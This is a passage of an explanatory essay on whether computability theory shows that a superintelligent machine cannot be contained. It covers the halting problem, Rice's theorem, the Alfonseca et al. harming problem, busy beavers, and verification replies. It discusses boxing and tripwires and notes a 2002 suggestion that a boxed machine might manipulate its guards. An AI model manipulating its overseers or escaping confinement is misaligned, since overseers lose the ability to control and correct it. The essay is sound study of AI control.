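# Can we decide in advance whether a superintelligent machine will harm humans, or whether it surpasses us? The arguments from computability

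## The question, and the computability theory behind it

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. In recent years, people debating artificial intelligence have drawn on it to claim that no general test can establish in advance whether a machine far more capable than people will harm anyone, and that no general test can establish whether a machine has surpassed us. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues for both claims from theorems about ordinary computer programs that date from between 1936 and 1953. The theorems have short proofs, and much of the later disagreement depends on their exact wording.

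A *superintelligence* is a hypothetical machine that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014 as "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". People worry about such a machine because this definition covers only its performance and leaves open how it works and what it is trying to do.

The idea of confining a superintelligent machine until someone has shown it to be safe is older than the computability argument. Bostrom's catalogue of control methods includes *boxing*, which means restricting what the machine can sense and do, and *tripwires* that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous. An experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2002 suggested that a machine that can only converse might still manipulate its guards, and in 2012 Roman Yampolskiy proposed limiting the machine to yes-or-no answers. Such restrictions make the machine less useful, and a perfectly isolated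 one would be harmless but no help to anyone. Boxing therefore makes most sense as a temporary measure, while experts examine the machine and release it once they are satisfied that it is safe. (Yampolskiy himself argued that no examination should satisfy them and that the machine should stay in the box regardless.) Ideally, the experts would have a procedure that correctly determines whether any given program is safe to run, but the computability argument is that no such procedure can exist.

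### Procedures and machines

A *decision problem* is a yes-or-no question that can be asked of each member of some class of inputs. An example is "Is this whole number prime?", where the inputs are the whole numbers. A decision problem is *decidable* if a single algorithm gives the right answer for every input in a finite time, and *undecidable* if no algorithm does. The prime number problem is decidable because we can check whether any smaller number greater than 1 divides the input.

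You can prove a problem decidable by exhibiting an algorithm that solves it. Proving a problem undecidable is harder because it requires an exact definition of an algorithm, which nobody had before the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for the informal notion: the method consists of finitely many exact instructions, it produces its result in finitely many steps, a person could carry it out with pencil and paper, and doing so takes no insight or ingenuity. Although the last condition is not a mathematical one, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann expected in 1928 that logicians would find such a method for deciding which formulas of first-order logic are provable, and they called the search for it the main problem of mathematical logic. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently supplied exact definitions and proved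 that no such method exists, and Hilbert and Ackermann removed the sentence stating their expectation from the next edition of their book.

Turing's definition is the one in general use. A *Turing machine* has a finite number of states and an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol. At every step, the current state and the symbol under the machine's reading head determine which symbol it writes, which direction it moves, and which state it enters next. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* has two states and starts on a tape of 0s. In state 1 it writes 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2 it writes 1, moves right and enters state 1. It therefore writes 010101... along the tape and never stops. Under the modern convention, a machine may also have a halting state, which makes it stop.

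No real computer has endless tape or endless time. The definition allows both so that no problem counts as unsolvable merely because somebody ran out of paper, and this makes negative results strong: if no Turing machine can solve a problem, then no actual computer can either, since it has less to work with. (The programs under examination get the same endless tape, and that half of the idealisation is easier to dispute.)

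Turing also found a way to write any machine's rules as a number. In his code, the first rule of the example above (in state 1, reading 0: write 0, move right, enter state 2) is 731335311. Since a program can be written as a number, one program can take another as its input. Turing used this to construct a *universal machine*, which takes the number of any Turing machine and an input for it, then reproduces what that machine would do by looking up its rules one at a time and carrying them out. An ordinary laptop is a universal machine, apart from its limited memory. A program can also take its own number as input, and the next proof depends on that.

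The step from "no Turing machine can do this" to "no procedure can do this" needs the *Church-Turing thesis*, the claim that every method meeting the informal conditions can be carried out by some Turing machine. Nobody can prove the thesis, because its notion of a method is informal. Fox (2024) notes in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Turing placed it "between a theorem and a definition". But the evidence for it is good. Church's definitions look nothing like Turing's yet pick out exactly the same functions, and nobody has produced a counterexample in some ninety years. Fox, a physicist, also defends a physical version of the thesis, which holds that nothing in known physics, including quantum computers, can compute a function that Turing machines cannot. If he is right, a superintelligent examiner might work much faster, but it still could not decide an undecidable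 problem.

### The halting problem

Given a program and an input, will the program eventually stop, or will it run forever? This is the *halting problem*. The usual proof that it is undecidable, which Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give in a single paragraph, goes like this:

1. Suppose that a program H solves the problem. H takes any program P and any input X, always finishes, and returns "yes" if P stops on X and "no" if P runs forever on X.
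2. Use H to write a new program Q. On receiving a program P, Q first runs H to find out whether P stops when its input is P itself. If H returns "yes", Q goes into an endless loop. If H returns "no", Q stops at once.
3. Q is a program like any other, so Q can be its own input. Run Q on Q.
4. If Q stops on Q, then H must have returned "yes" for that case, and on a "yes" Q loops forever. So Q does not stop.
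5. If Q runs forever on Q, then H must have returned "no", and on a "no" Q stops at once. So Q does stop.
6. Both possibilities contradict themselves. H was the only questionable ingredient, so H does not exist.

Logicians call this a *diagonal* argument, after the diagonal of a table that has a row for every program, a column for every program as input, and either "stops" or "runs forever" in each cell. Each diagonal cell shows what a program does when given itself as input. Q does the opposite of every diagonal entry, so it differs from every row in at least one cell, and no row can be Q's. But Q is a program, so the table must have a row for it.

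The proof also shows how to construct a counterexample for any actual program proposed as a halting tester. If we put the program in place of H and build the corresponding Q, the program will either give the wrong answer about whether Q halts when run on Q, or give no answer.

Textbooks usually credit this theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, as Alfonseca and colleagues do. Jack Copeland questioned the attribution in 2004, as Lucas (2021) notes in *The origins of the halting problem*. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur in Turing's paper and that he designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved other problems undecidable, including whether a machine ever prints a given symbol, which is exactly as hard as deciding whether a machine halts. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis's 1958 textbook put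 the name "halting problem" into print. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since he came up with the machines, the numbering of programs and the universal machine.

If a program stops, we can confirm this by running it for a finite time. If it never stops, running it cannot confirm that, because a program still running after a billion steps might stop at the next one. The halting problem is therefore *semi-decidable*, meaning that an algorithm can confirm every "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no".

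A program that runs forever also doesn't have to look stuck. Hamkins and Nenu describe one that searches for twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and prints a digit for each new pair. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. If there is a last pair, the program will print its digit and then search ever larger numbers for another without ever repeating itself, so it will still appear to an observer to be making progress.

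No method can confirm every case of a program running forever, even if it reads the program instead of running it. If such a method existed, we could alternate between running one step of it and one step of the program. Eventually, either the program would halt or the method would confirm that it never will. That would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. Reading a program does settle some cases. For example, two lines of rules are enough to show that the 0101 machine never stops.

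### Reduction and Rice's theorem

Once one problem is known to be undecidable, others can be proved undecidable by *reduction*, without a new diagonal argument. Problem A reduces to problem B if there is a procedure that turns every case of A into a case of B whose answer also settles the original case. If A is undecidable, B must be too, since an algorithm for B would also solve A. A proof by reduction that B is undecidable therefore translates a problem already known to be undecidable into B. Translating B into the halting problem would show only that B is no harder than halting.

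For example, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it outputs 1 on some input. Suppose one could. For any program P and input X, we can write a new program T that ignores its own input, runs P on X, and outputs 1 when that finishes. If P halts on X, T outputs 1 on every input. If P runs forever on X, T outputs nothing. So T outputs 1 on some input exactly when P halts on X, and applying the supposed algorithm to T would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The argument only requires writing T, which takes finite time, and not running it.

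The number 1 plays no real part in that proof, and in the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice showed how far it generalises. A program may run forever on some inputs, so the function it computes may have gaps. Mathematicians call a function with possible gaps a *partial* function. *Rice's theorem* is then the following:

> Let S be a set of partial functions that programs can compute. If S contains at least one such function but not all of them, then no algorithm decides, for every program, whether the function it computes belongs to S.

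The proof needs only a small change to T. Call a program a member if its function is in S. Suppose first that a program that runs forever on every input is not a member, and let B be a program that is. Given P and X, let T be the program that first runs P on X and then does what B would do with T's input. If P stops on X, T computes the same function as B, so it is a member. If P runs forever, T computes the same function as the program that never stops, so it is not a member. An algorithm for membership would therefore decide halting. If the program that never stops is a member, the same argument applies to non-membership.

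Rice's theorem covers *semantic* properties, which depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. "Outputs 1 on some input" is semantic, because if two programs compute the same function, either both have the property or neither does. "Has fewer than 100 states" is *syntactic*, because it depends on how a Turing machine works as well as on what it computes. If a five-state machine is given a hundred more states that no rule ever leads to, it computes the same function but no longer has fewer than 100 states. Since no set S of functions corresponds to this property, Rice's theorem does not apply. Some machines have the property and others lack it, but we can decide which by counting the states in a machine's list of rules. Speed is also syntactic. We can decide whether a program stops on input 0 within a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps.

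The restriction is easy to omit. Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, which is false because a machine's number of states is such a property and is decidable. Fox denies that the theorem can in general settle which traits of machines are decidable. Some syntactic properties are undecidable too. For example, whether a machine ever prints a certain symbol, even if it later erases it, depends on how the machine works, and Turing proved this undecidable by other means. Rice's theorem doesn't determine whether such properties are decidable.

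### One algorithm, all cases

Each of these theorems rules out a single algorithm that is right about every case. None of them implies that there is a particular program whose behavior nobody could ever learn, so "undecidable" does not mean "unknowable". For one program and one input, a correct algorithm trivially exists, because either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" is right. Finding out which one is right may be easy, as with the 0101 machine, or very hard, as with a search for twin primes, but undecidability is not what makes it hard. A correct algorithm also exists for any finite collection of programs, since it can look up the answers in a table.

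Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of proof implies a related limit on what people can prove. For any list of axioms that an algorithm can check and that proves only truths, some program runs forever but cannot be proved to do so from those axioms. Otherwise, a search through all possible proofs would solve the halting problem. The limit depends on the axioms, since others may prove that this program runs forever but leave the question open for a different program.

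Anyone who knows the tester's answer can work out whether Q stops when run on itself. If the tester returns "no, it runs forever", Q stops, which anyone can confirm by running it. If the tester returns "yes, it stops", Q loops forever, and its code shows why. A programmer can patch the tester to get this case right, but the patched tester is a new program, and a new Q can be built from it that it cannot judge correctly.

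## The argument that no procedure can decide whether a machine will harm humans

### Viruses and railway switches

Computer scientists used undecidability to prove limits on safety testing long before anyone applied it to superintelligence, starting with computer viruses. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, counts a program as a virus if it can insert a copy of itself, perhaps with some changes, into other programs. This definition requires spreading but not damage, so a program that asked your permission, compressed your files to save disk space and attached itself to them would also be a virus.

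The proof is a diagonal argument like the one for halting. Suppose that a program D correctly tells viruses from all other programs. Cohen's "contradictory virus" runs D on its own text. If D returns "not a virus", it infects another program, and if D returns "virus", it does nothing. Either verdict is wrong, so D does not exist. (Getting hold of its own text is no obstacle for a virus, which has to copy that text anyway.)

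Cohen pointed out that this doesn't make any particular virus undetectable. His sample virus put the line 1234567 at the top of every file it infected, so a checker that refuses to run files with that first line will stop it. But an attacker who knows about the checker can change the line to 123456. Cohen concluded that a defender can detect any given virus, but an attacker can get around any given detector. The only policy he considered provably safe was "isolationism", in which users share no programs or data, and he thought it unacceptable for anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work. Boxing involves the same trade-off between safety and usefulness. People went on writing virus scanners anyway. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, sums up the attitude as "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", meaning that one changes the problem and aims for something that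 works well in practice.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, applied the argument about computer viruses to moral choice. Some engineers had suggested programming armed robots with the laws of war so that they would behave better than human soldiers. Englert and his co-authors answered with a series of trolley problems, thought experiments about a runaway tram and someone who can redirect it. In the first, every option hurts somebody, so there is no right choice. In the next two there is a right choice, but in one case it depends on whether a villain will change her mind, and in the other on a rusted switch that nobody knows about. In the last, there is a right choice, the robot making it has all the information, and nothing is left to chance. An engineer with a bad record delivers software for a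 railway switch tower, together with its complete source code. The robot must keep her in custody if any input would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working, and let her go if none would.

No algorithm can make this choice correctly in every case. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem:

1. Take any program B and any input y for it.
2. Write switch software A that reads an input of length n and runs B on y for n steps. If B has stopped by then, A sends the train onto the closed track. If not, A does nothing. Either way, A then finishes.
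3. If B stops on y after, say, 5,000 steps, every input of length 5,000 or more causes an accident. If B never stops on y, no input does.
4. So a robot that always judged the engineer correctly would solve the halting problem.

The software in this proof finishes on every input, in a time roughly proportional to the input's length, and anyone can find out what it does on a given input by running it. The undecidability comes entirely from the infinite number of inputs. The proof is therefore not open to the natural suspicion that such proofs only concern programs with endless loops, which no sensible engineer would accept.

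In the military version, drones land on suspicious cars, inspect the autopilot's code, and use deadly force if and only if the code is malicious. Englert and colleagues conceded that the cases in which such a drone must fail might be rare and artificial, because the theorem is about the worst case, and they made no claim about whether a human inspector would do better. They also worried that governments would cite the theorem to excuse war crimes as unavoidable errors. They recommended, among other things, that manufacturers supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. This is compatible with the theorem because a manufacturer only has to prove something about its own software.

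### The harming problem

Alfonseca and colleagues posted their argument in 2016 and published a revised version in 2021. They consider a program R that takes an input D, representing the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. They define a procedure Harm(R, D) that returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. A second procedure, Control(R, D), calls Harm, disables R if the answer is TRUE, and allows it to run otherwise. The *harming problem* is to compute Harm for every R and D, and the *containment problem* is to do the same for Control.

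In the 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that experts can test the machine in a perfect box, at no risk to anyone, and ask if even then they could reliably decide whether to let it out. The proof needs only one program that everybody would agree is harmful, called HarmHumans(), which does its damage in a finite time, so it doesn't depend on a definition of harm.

From this they build a program called HaltHarm. It takes a Turing machine T and an input I, and it has two lines: first run T on I, then run HarmHumans(). Theorem 1, that the harming problem is undecidable, follows in a few steps:

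1. Suppose that Harm exists, so that it always finishes and always returns the right answer.
2. For any T and I, apply Harm to the program HaltHarm with the pair (T, I) as its input.
3. If T stops on I, HaltHarm reaches its second line and people come to harm, so Harm returns TRUE.
4. If T runs forever on I, HaltHarm never reaches its second line. The first line harms nobody, because a Turing machine only writes symbols on its own tape. So Harm returns FALSE.
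5. Harm therefore returns TRUE exactly when T stops on I. It would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so Harm does not exist.

This is a direct reduction and does not use Rice's theorem. It is doubtful that Rice's theorem covers harm, although Alfonseca and colleagues give "harm humans" as an example of a property to which it applies. The theorem is about the function a program computes, and harm may not be a property of that function, since two programs could compute the same function while only one of them harms somebody as it runs. Counting every action as part of the output would fix this, but the direct proof works without that change.

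The proof also doesn't need the abstract's claim that strict containment requires simulating the superintelligence. The reason given for that claim is that the test itself must not hurt anyone, so the examiners would have to run R in isolation and watch. But an examiner can also read a program's code. If the code contains no harmful operation and no way of reaching one, the examiner can tell that the program is harmless without simulating it. The claim about simulation is therefore too strong, but the theorem still holds because the reduction rules out every algorithm for the harming problem, whether it works by simulating or by reading.

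In this idealised setting, the harming problem is semi-decidable. An examiner can confirm that R does harm on D by simulating it with the harmful operation disconnected and waiting for R to call that operation. If R ever makes the call, it will do so after a finite time. But no algorithm can confirm every case in which R never makes the call. Safety testing needs to confirm these cases, because the examiners want to certify the harmless programs.

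Control fails for the same reason as Harm. If it always allowed harmless programs and always disabled harmful ones, its decisions would solve the harming problem. The impossibility depends on both requirements. A controller that disables everything is easy to write and lets no harmful program run, but it also stops every useful program.

### From all programs to one machine

Theorem 1 is about all programs, whereas a superintelligence would be one program. For one program with one fixed input, a correct algorithm trivially exists, just as it does for halting. To apply to a particular machine, the argument needs infinitely many cases, which Assumption 2 in the paper is meant to supply. The assumption is that the superintelligent program R can simulate a universal machine, that its possible inputs D include everything a universal machine could take as input, and that the language of R contains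 at least one explicit operation that harms humans, namely HarmHumans().

The proof of Theorem 1 already shows that harm can be undecidable even for a single program, because the program given to Harm was always HaltHarm and only the pair (T, I) changed. Even if the examiners know every line of HaltHarm's code, they have no algorithm that decides, for every input, whether it will do harm. The same is true of any program R that can be made to behave like HaltHarm by choosing its input. More exactly, some algorithm must turn every pair (T, I) into a state of the world D such that R does harm on D if and only if T stops on I. Corollary 3, that the containment problem is incomputable, then holds for R alone, so no algorithm decides, for every state of the world, whether to let this machine act. This would matter to the examiners because they can't know beforehand which state of the world the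 machine will meet.

Read literally, Assumption 2 doesn't guarantee this condition. Suppose a program takes any other program as input, runs it in a sealed simulation and prints the result. Its programmer wrote it in a language that includes HarmHumans() but never used that instruction. The program can simulate a universal machine, it accepts every input that a universal machine accepts, and its language contains the harmful operation. Yet it harms nobody on any input, so an algorithm that always prints FALSE is right about all of them. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline", is in effect a universal machine. Such a man can work through any program by hand, including one that calls HarmHumans(), without harming anyone.

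The corollary requires a machine that carries out any program its input describes, including a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they call the superintelligent machine a "super-set" of the Turing machines. They think a superintelligence would be this general because we would want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and for such work it would need a general-purpose language and the state of the world as input. This is a good reason to expect a machine that could run any program, but a much weaker reason to expect one that would act on any program it happened to encounter in the world. Computability theory can't settle whether a machine would do that, because it depends on how somebody builds the machine.

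### Goldbach's conjecture as a safety question

The pair (T, I) in the proof can be anything, which makes it hard to picture what a difficult case looks like. Here is one. Consider the following program, G:

1. Start with n = 4.
2. Check whether n is the sum of two prime numbers by trying all pairs of smaller primes.
3. If it is, increase n by 2 and go back to step 2. If it isn't, run HarmHumans().

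G checks each even number above 2 in turn to see whether it is the sum of two primes, as 4 is 2 + 2, 6 is 3 + 3 and 8 is 3 + 5. It does harm only if it finds a number that is not. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, G searches forever and harms nobody, but if it is false, G eventually reaches a counterexample and does its harm. Deciding whether G will harm humans therefore requires settling Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have not managed to do.

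G is simple, and nothing in it is hidden. In 2016, Aaronson announced in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that his student Adam Yedidia had built a Turing machine with 4,888 states that halts if and only if the conjecture is false. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 states are enough, and the proof assistant Lean, which checks every step of a formal proof, has confirmed the construction. The full table of rules for a 25-state machine would fit on a sheet of paper.

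One can write a program like G for any conjecture that every whole number has some property, provided a computer can check each number in finite time. The Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, can be put in this form, and there is a 744-state machine for it. If somebody attached HarmHumans() to these searches, a program that solved the harming problem would settle all of the conjectures. It would be much more surprising if such a program existed than it is that none does.

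G itself is decidable, though, because it has one correct verdict, and someone may yet prove which it is. An examiner can also reject G without settling the conjecture, since the program contains an open instruction to harm people and does nothing that anyone needs. A hard case would be a bigger problem for examiners if it were buried in a program that people wanted to run, but the theorem doesn't establish how often this would happen.

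### Busy beavers

Alfonseca and colleagues chose a different illustration, the *busy beaver*, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Some Turing machines with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, eventually stop when started on a tape of 0s, and others run forever. Among those that stop, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most 1s on its tape. Σ(n) is that number of 1s, and S(n) is the largest number of steps any of these machines takes before stopping. No algorithm computes S(n) for every n. If one did, we could decide whether an n-state machine ever stops when started on a tape of 0s by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that would never stop.

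Alfonseca and colleagues ask us to imagine trying to prevent a program from being a busy beaver, rather than from causing harm. When they wrote, nobody could do this even for machines with five states. The best five-state machine known had stopped after 47,176,870 steps and left 4,098 ones, but about 40 others had not stopped, and nobody had proved that they never would. Because these machines are far simpler than the AI systems people use every day, Alfonseca and colleagues suggested that inspecting a superintelligence for harm must be harder still.

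The five-state case was settled in 2024, when an online group called the Busy Beaver Challenge, most of whose members had no academic post, completed a proof that S(5) is 47,176,870 and Σ(5) is 4,098. This confirmed that the existing record holder could not be beaten. Blanchard and colleagues describe the proof. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but many differ only in the names of their states or in rules they never use, and removing the duplicates leaves 181,385,789. The group then wrote "deciders", algorithms that each determine whether the machines in a large family stop. Most of the deciders for machines that never stop look for a set of configurations (each one being the machine's state, position and tape contents) that includes the starting one, includes none in which the machine stops, and that the machine can't leave. A machine that starts in such a set will run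 forever, so there is no need to simulate it.

None of the deciders could settle thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10^51 steps and then settles into a loop. The proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long. The group wrote the entire proof in Coq, another proof assistant, so readers don't have to trust that the group covered every machine. The group's monthly bulletin on BusyBeaverWiki, *TMBR* (2026), reports that contributors finished translating the proof into Lean in July 2026, most of it with the help of the AI model Claude.

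The new proof doesn't affect the theorem, because five-state machines are a finite collection, and for every finite collection some algorithm gives the right answers. Alfonseca and colleagues noted in the 2021 version that the busy beaver problem can be decidable for a given number of states, n, but that the complexity of the algorithm has to grow without limit as n does. The new proof fits that description, since it has no universal method, only many partial ones, and people had to solve some machines one by one. In 1990 the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the two five-state values. Now that they have been proved, the five-state case is no longer good evidence that even tiny programs are too hard for us to analyze.

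The comparison regains some of its force with six states. Alfonseca and colleagues reported a record of more than 10^36,534 steps. The current lower bound for S(6), 2↑↑↑5, is far larger. A tower of exponents 2^2^2^... with 65,536 twos gives the number of twos in a second tower, and the value of that second tower is 2↑↑↑5. Nobody can run a machine for that many steps to check whether it stops.

About 1,214 six-state machines were still unsolved when Blanchard and colleagues wrote. BusyBeaverWiki reports a clear rise in the number solved in September 2026, largely because contributors were using AI solvers more. Whether one of the unsolved machines, called Antihydra, ever stops depends on a simple sequence. The sequence starts with 8, and each even number x is followed by 3x/2 and each odd number x by (3x − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra stops if the sequence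 has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A heuristic estimate puts the probability of this at less than one in 10^224,000,000, but nobody has proved that it never happens, and the problem resembles the notoriously difficult Collatz conjecture. If a program ran Antihydra and called HarmHumans() when it stopped, examiners could be practically certain that the program was harmless and still be unable to prove it. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they present this as keeping up a tradition of such predictions and know that Brady's turned out to be wrong.

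As Alfonseca and colleagues define harm, inspecting a superintelligence for harm and identifying a busy beaver are equally hard in the technical sense, although they believe the first is harder "from a computability point of view". A solver for the halting problem would answer every case of Harm, because we can write a program that simulates R on D and stops only if R calls HarmHumans(), then use the solver to find out whether that program stops. It would also identify every busy beaver. Conversely, a solver for either of these problems would solve the halting problem. A superintelligence would no doubt take more work to inspect than a five-state machine, but that is a claim about effort, which the theorem doesn't support.

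### A harmless program that the usual axioms cannot clear

In the difficult cases so far, nobody has found a proof. For some other programs, the standard axioms of mathematics provably cannot settle whether the program does harm. These axioms, called ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), are enough to derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. Let Z be a program that lists every possible proof from ZFC and runs HarmHumans() if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. Z does harm if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, then Z is harmless, but ZFC cannot prove this, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

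Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit Turing machine of this kind, using 7,910 states. Their machine tests a different statement that ZFC also cannot prove. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists smaller machines that others have found, including one with 748 states from 2016 and one with 432 from August 2025. The smallest so far has 215 states; Vladimir Reshetnikov found it in October 2026 and formalised it with the help of Claude. If ZFC is consistent and proves no falsehoods about whether machines stop, it cannot prove the value of S(n) for any n from 215 upwards. Since ZFC can prove the value of S(5), the smallest n for which it cannot prove S(n) is between 6 and 215. Aaronson has conjectured that it is no higher than 20.

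This result and Theorem 1 establish different things. Z is a single program, and almost every mathematician would agree that it will never do any harm. ZFC cannot prove this, but ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is consistent" can. Every harmless program can be proved harmless from some set of true axioms, since its harmlessness could itself be added as an axiom. Theorem 1 still holds, because no algorithm can tell in every case which of these added axioms are true.

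This makes little practical difference to an examiner. If she insists on a proof from ZFC before releasing anything, she must turn away Z, which is harmless. She won't release anything dangerous, as long as what ZFC proves about programs is true. The only machines like Z that mathematicians have found so far are ones they built so that their harmlessness couldn't be proved, so she loses nothing anyone wanted by turning them away.

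### What the authors claimed and what the press reported

Alfonseca and colleagues are more careful in the body of their paper than in its title. They explain that the corollary means "no single algorithm" can solve every instance of the containment problem. They point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day, confident for all practical purposes that it won't. They doubt that we could be as confident about a superintelligence, but say that computability theory cannot answer that question.

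Some of these qualifications appeared only in the 2021 version. The 2016 preprint doesn't include the remark that the busy beaver problem may be decidable for a given n, or the passage saying that, at best, we would have to live with a small error rate. Its abstract says that containment is impossible in principle, while the 2021 abstract says that *total* containment is impossible in principle. Both versions are titled *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*.

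Press coverage mostly followed the paper's title. The technology site Motherboard reported in 2016 that once an AI becomes superintelligent "it will be impossible to contain it", and wrongly described the proof as a paradox about simulating a machine that already simulates everything else. In 2021 the Max Planck Society made an equally strong claim about its own researchers' work. Its press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, said the team had shown it to be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI", although further down it correctly says that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm. The theorem does not show that control is impossible. It leaves open whether a machine could be confined to a box, and the 2021 paper assumes a perfect box for the sake of argument. It also leaves open whether people could control a machine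 by blocking more than they strictly need to.

Motherboard added that the result was theoretical and guaranteed nothing about the real world. It also objected that even if one algorithm can't predict what another will do, we might still be able to make a machine behave properly from the start. Alfonseca replied that if superintelligent AI were possible, he did not believe anyone could guarantee that it would never hurt people. He may be right, but Theorem 1 alone does not show it, because the theorem is about judging any program we are given, and the objection was about choosing which program to build.

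## The reply that a machine can be built so that it can be checked

People who reply to Alfonseca and colleagues most often accept their theorem but point out that nobody has to run an arbitrary program. Whoever builds a machine also chooses its program, so people who want a safe machine can consider only programs they can prove safe.

### The Cambridge response

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made this reply in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, published in February 2021, a few weeks after the paper came out. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone can predict what this program will do, although no procedure can predict what every program will do. CSER compares this to mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute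 every statement. Engineers likewise reason about the particular program they are writing, and they can write it so that it is easier to reason about.

CSER knew that Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to block this reply with Assumption 2, under which a superintelligence can run any program. It answered that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems we want solved are not arbitrary, so a machine could surpass people at all of them without this ability. CSER also doubted that a machine that systematically ran arbitrary programs would deserve to be called superintelligent, since a clever machine would choose routines likely to finish and to help with its task. Turing's man with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing what to calculate.

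I think most of this is right, except CSER's claim that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Nobody designed Antihydra, the six-state machine whose halting depends on a Collatz-like sequence. People found it when they listed all the small machines and tried to determine whether each one halts. A search can therefore produce hard cases that nobody intended. This matters because engineers create the most important part of a modern AI system by search rather than by hand. They write a training procedure, which searches for billions of numbers that make the system perform well.

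CSER's reply therefore applies better to a program that people wrote to be understood than to one produced by training. CSER denies that computability theory makes the consequences of running an AI unpredictable. But it accepts that they may be unpredictable in practice, because complex programs have unintended effects, and it calls this a great potential source of risk.

### Rejecting whatever has no proof

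A *verifier* is a procedure that examines a program and either certifies or rejects it. It is *sound* if it never certifies an unsafe program, and *complete* if it certifies every safe one. A verifier that always finished and was both sound and complete would solve the halting problem, so none exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A verifier that certifies exactly the programs that contain no harmful instruction is sound, but it also rejects safe programs whose harmful instructions never run because they depend on a condition that can never be true.

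Better verifiers reason about the conditions. Consider this loop:

1. Start with n = 4.
2. If n is even, increase n by 2 and repeat this step. If n is odd, run HarmHumans().

The loop never ends, so running it cannot show that it is harmless. An *invariant* can. This is a statement that is true when the loop starts and stays true each time round. Here the invariant is "n is even", and the proof consists of three checks:

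- The invariant is true at the start, because 4 is even.
- Each round preserves it, because adding 2 to an even number gives an even number.
- While it is true, the program never takes the harmful branch.

These checks cover infinitely many rounds. Most of the deciders that settled the five-state busy beaver machines worked in the same way.

The method is harder to apply to G, the program that does harm if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. "n is even" is an invariant of G too, but it doesn't rule out the harmful branch, which depends on whether n is the sum of two primes. A sufficient invariant would have to include that n is always such a sum, and proving this means proving Goldbach's conjecture. A verifier that has only the rules for odd and even numbers will certify the loop above and reject G. If the conjecture is true, rejecting G is a false alarm, but it doesn't let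 a harmful program through.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated an appeal to verification. Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that it works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input. But unrestricted input is not an obstacle in itself. Suppose that a medical pump repeats the following steps forever. It reads a requested dose, and if the dose is positive and would bring the total given so far to at most 10 units, it delivers the dose and adds it to the total. Otherwise it does nothing. "The total is at most 10" is an invariant whatever requests arrive, even if a malicious program sends them. The restriction is on how the pump responds to its input, and the programmer controls that. (Whether 10 units are safe for the patient is a separate question, which the invariant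 doesn't touch.)

Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes how this works in practice. With a tool such as Dafny, the programmer writes the invariants, and the tool turns them into logical formulas and passes these to an automatic solver. More automatic methods simplify the program by discarding detail, which keeps them sound but produces false alarms. They can restore some of the detail to eliminate a false alarm, but this process may go on forever without reaching a proof. Small changes to the code can also cause failures. Renaming a variable can make a proof fail, and Amazon Web Services has found that code in its production projects stops verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits. These failures waste engineers' time, but a sound verifier withholds its certificate in every case.

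### Letting the builder supply the proof

An examiner who receives a finished program has to find the invariants herself, and no algorithm can do this for every safe program. The builder is in a better position, because he knows why he expects the program to be safe. In the 1990s the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee proposed a division of labour called *proof-carrying code*:

1. The user of the program publishes a safety policy, such as "the program never writes outside its own memory".
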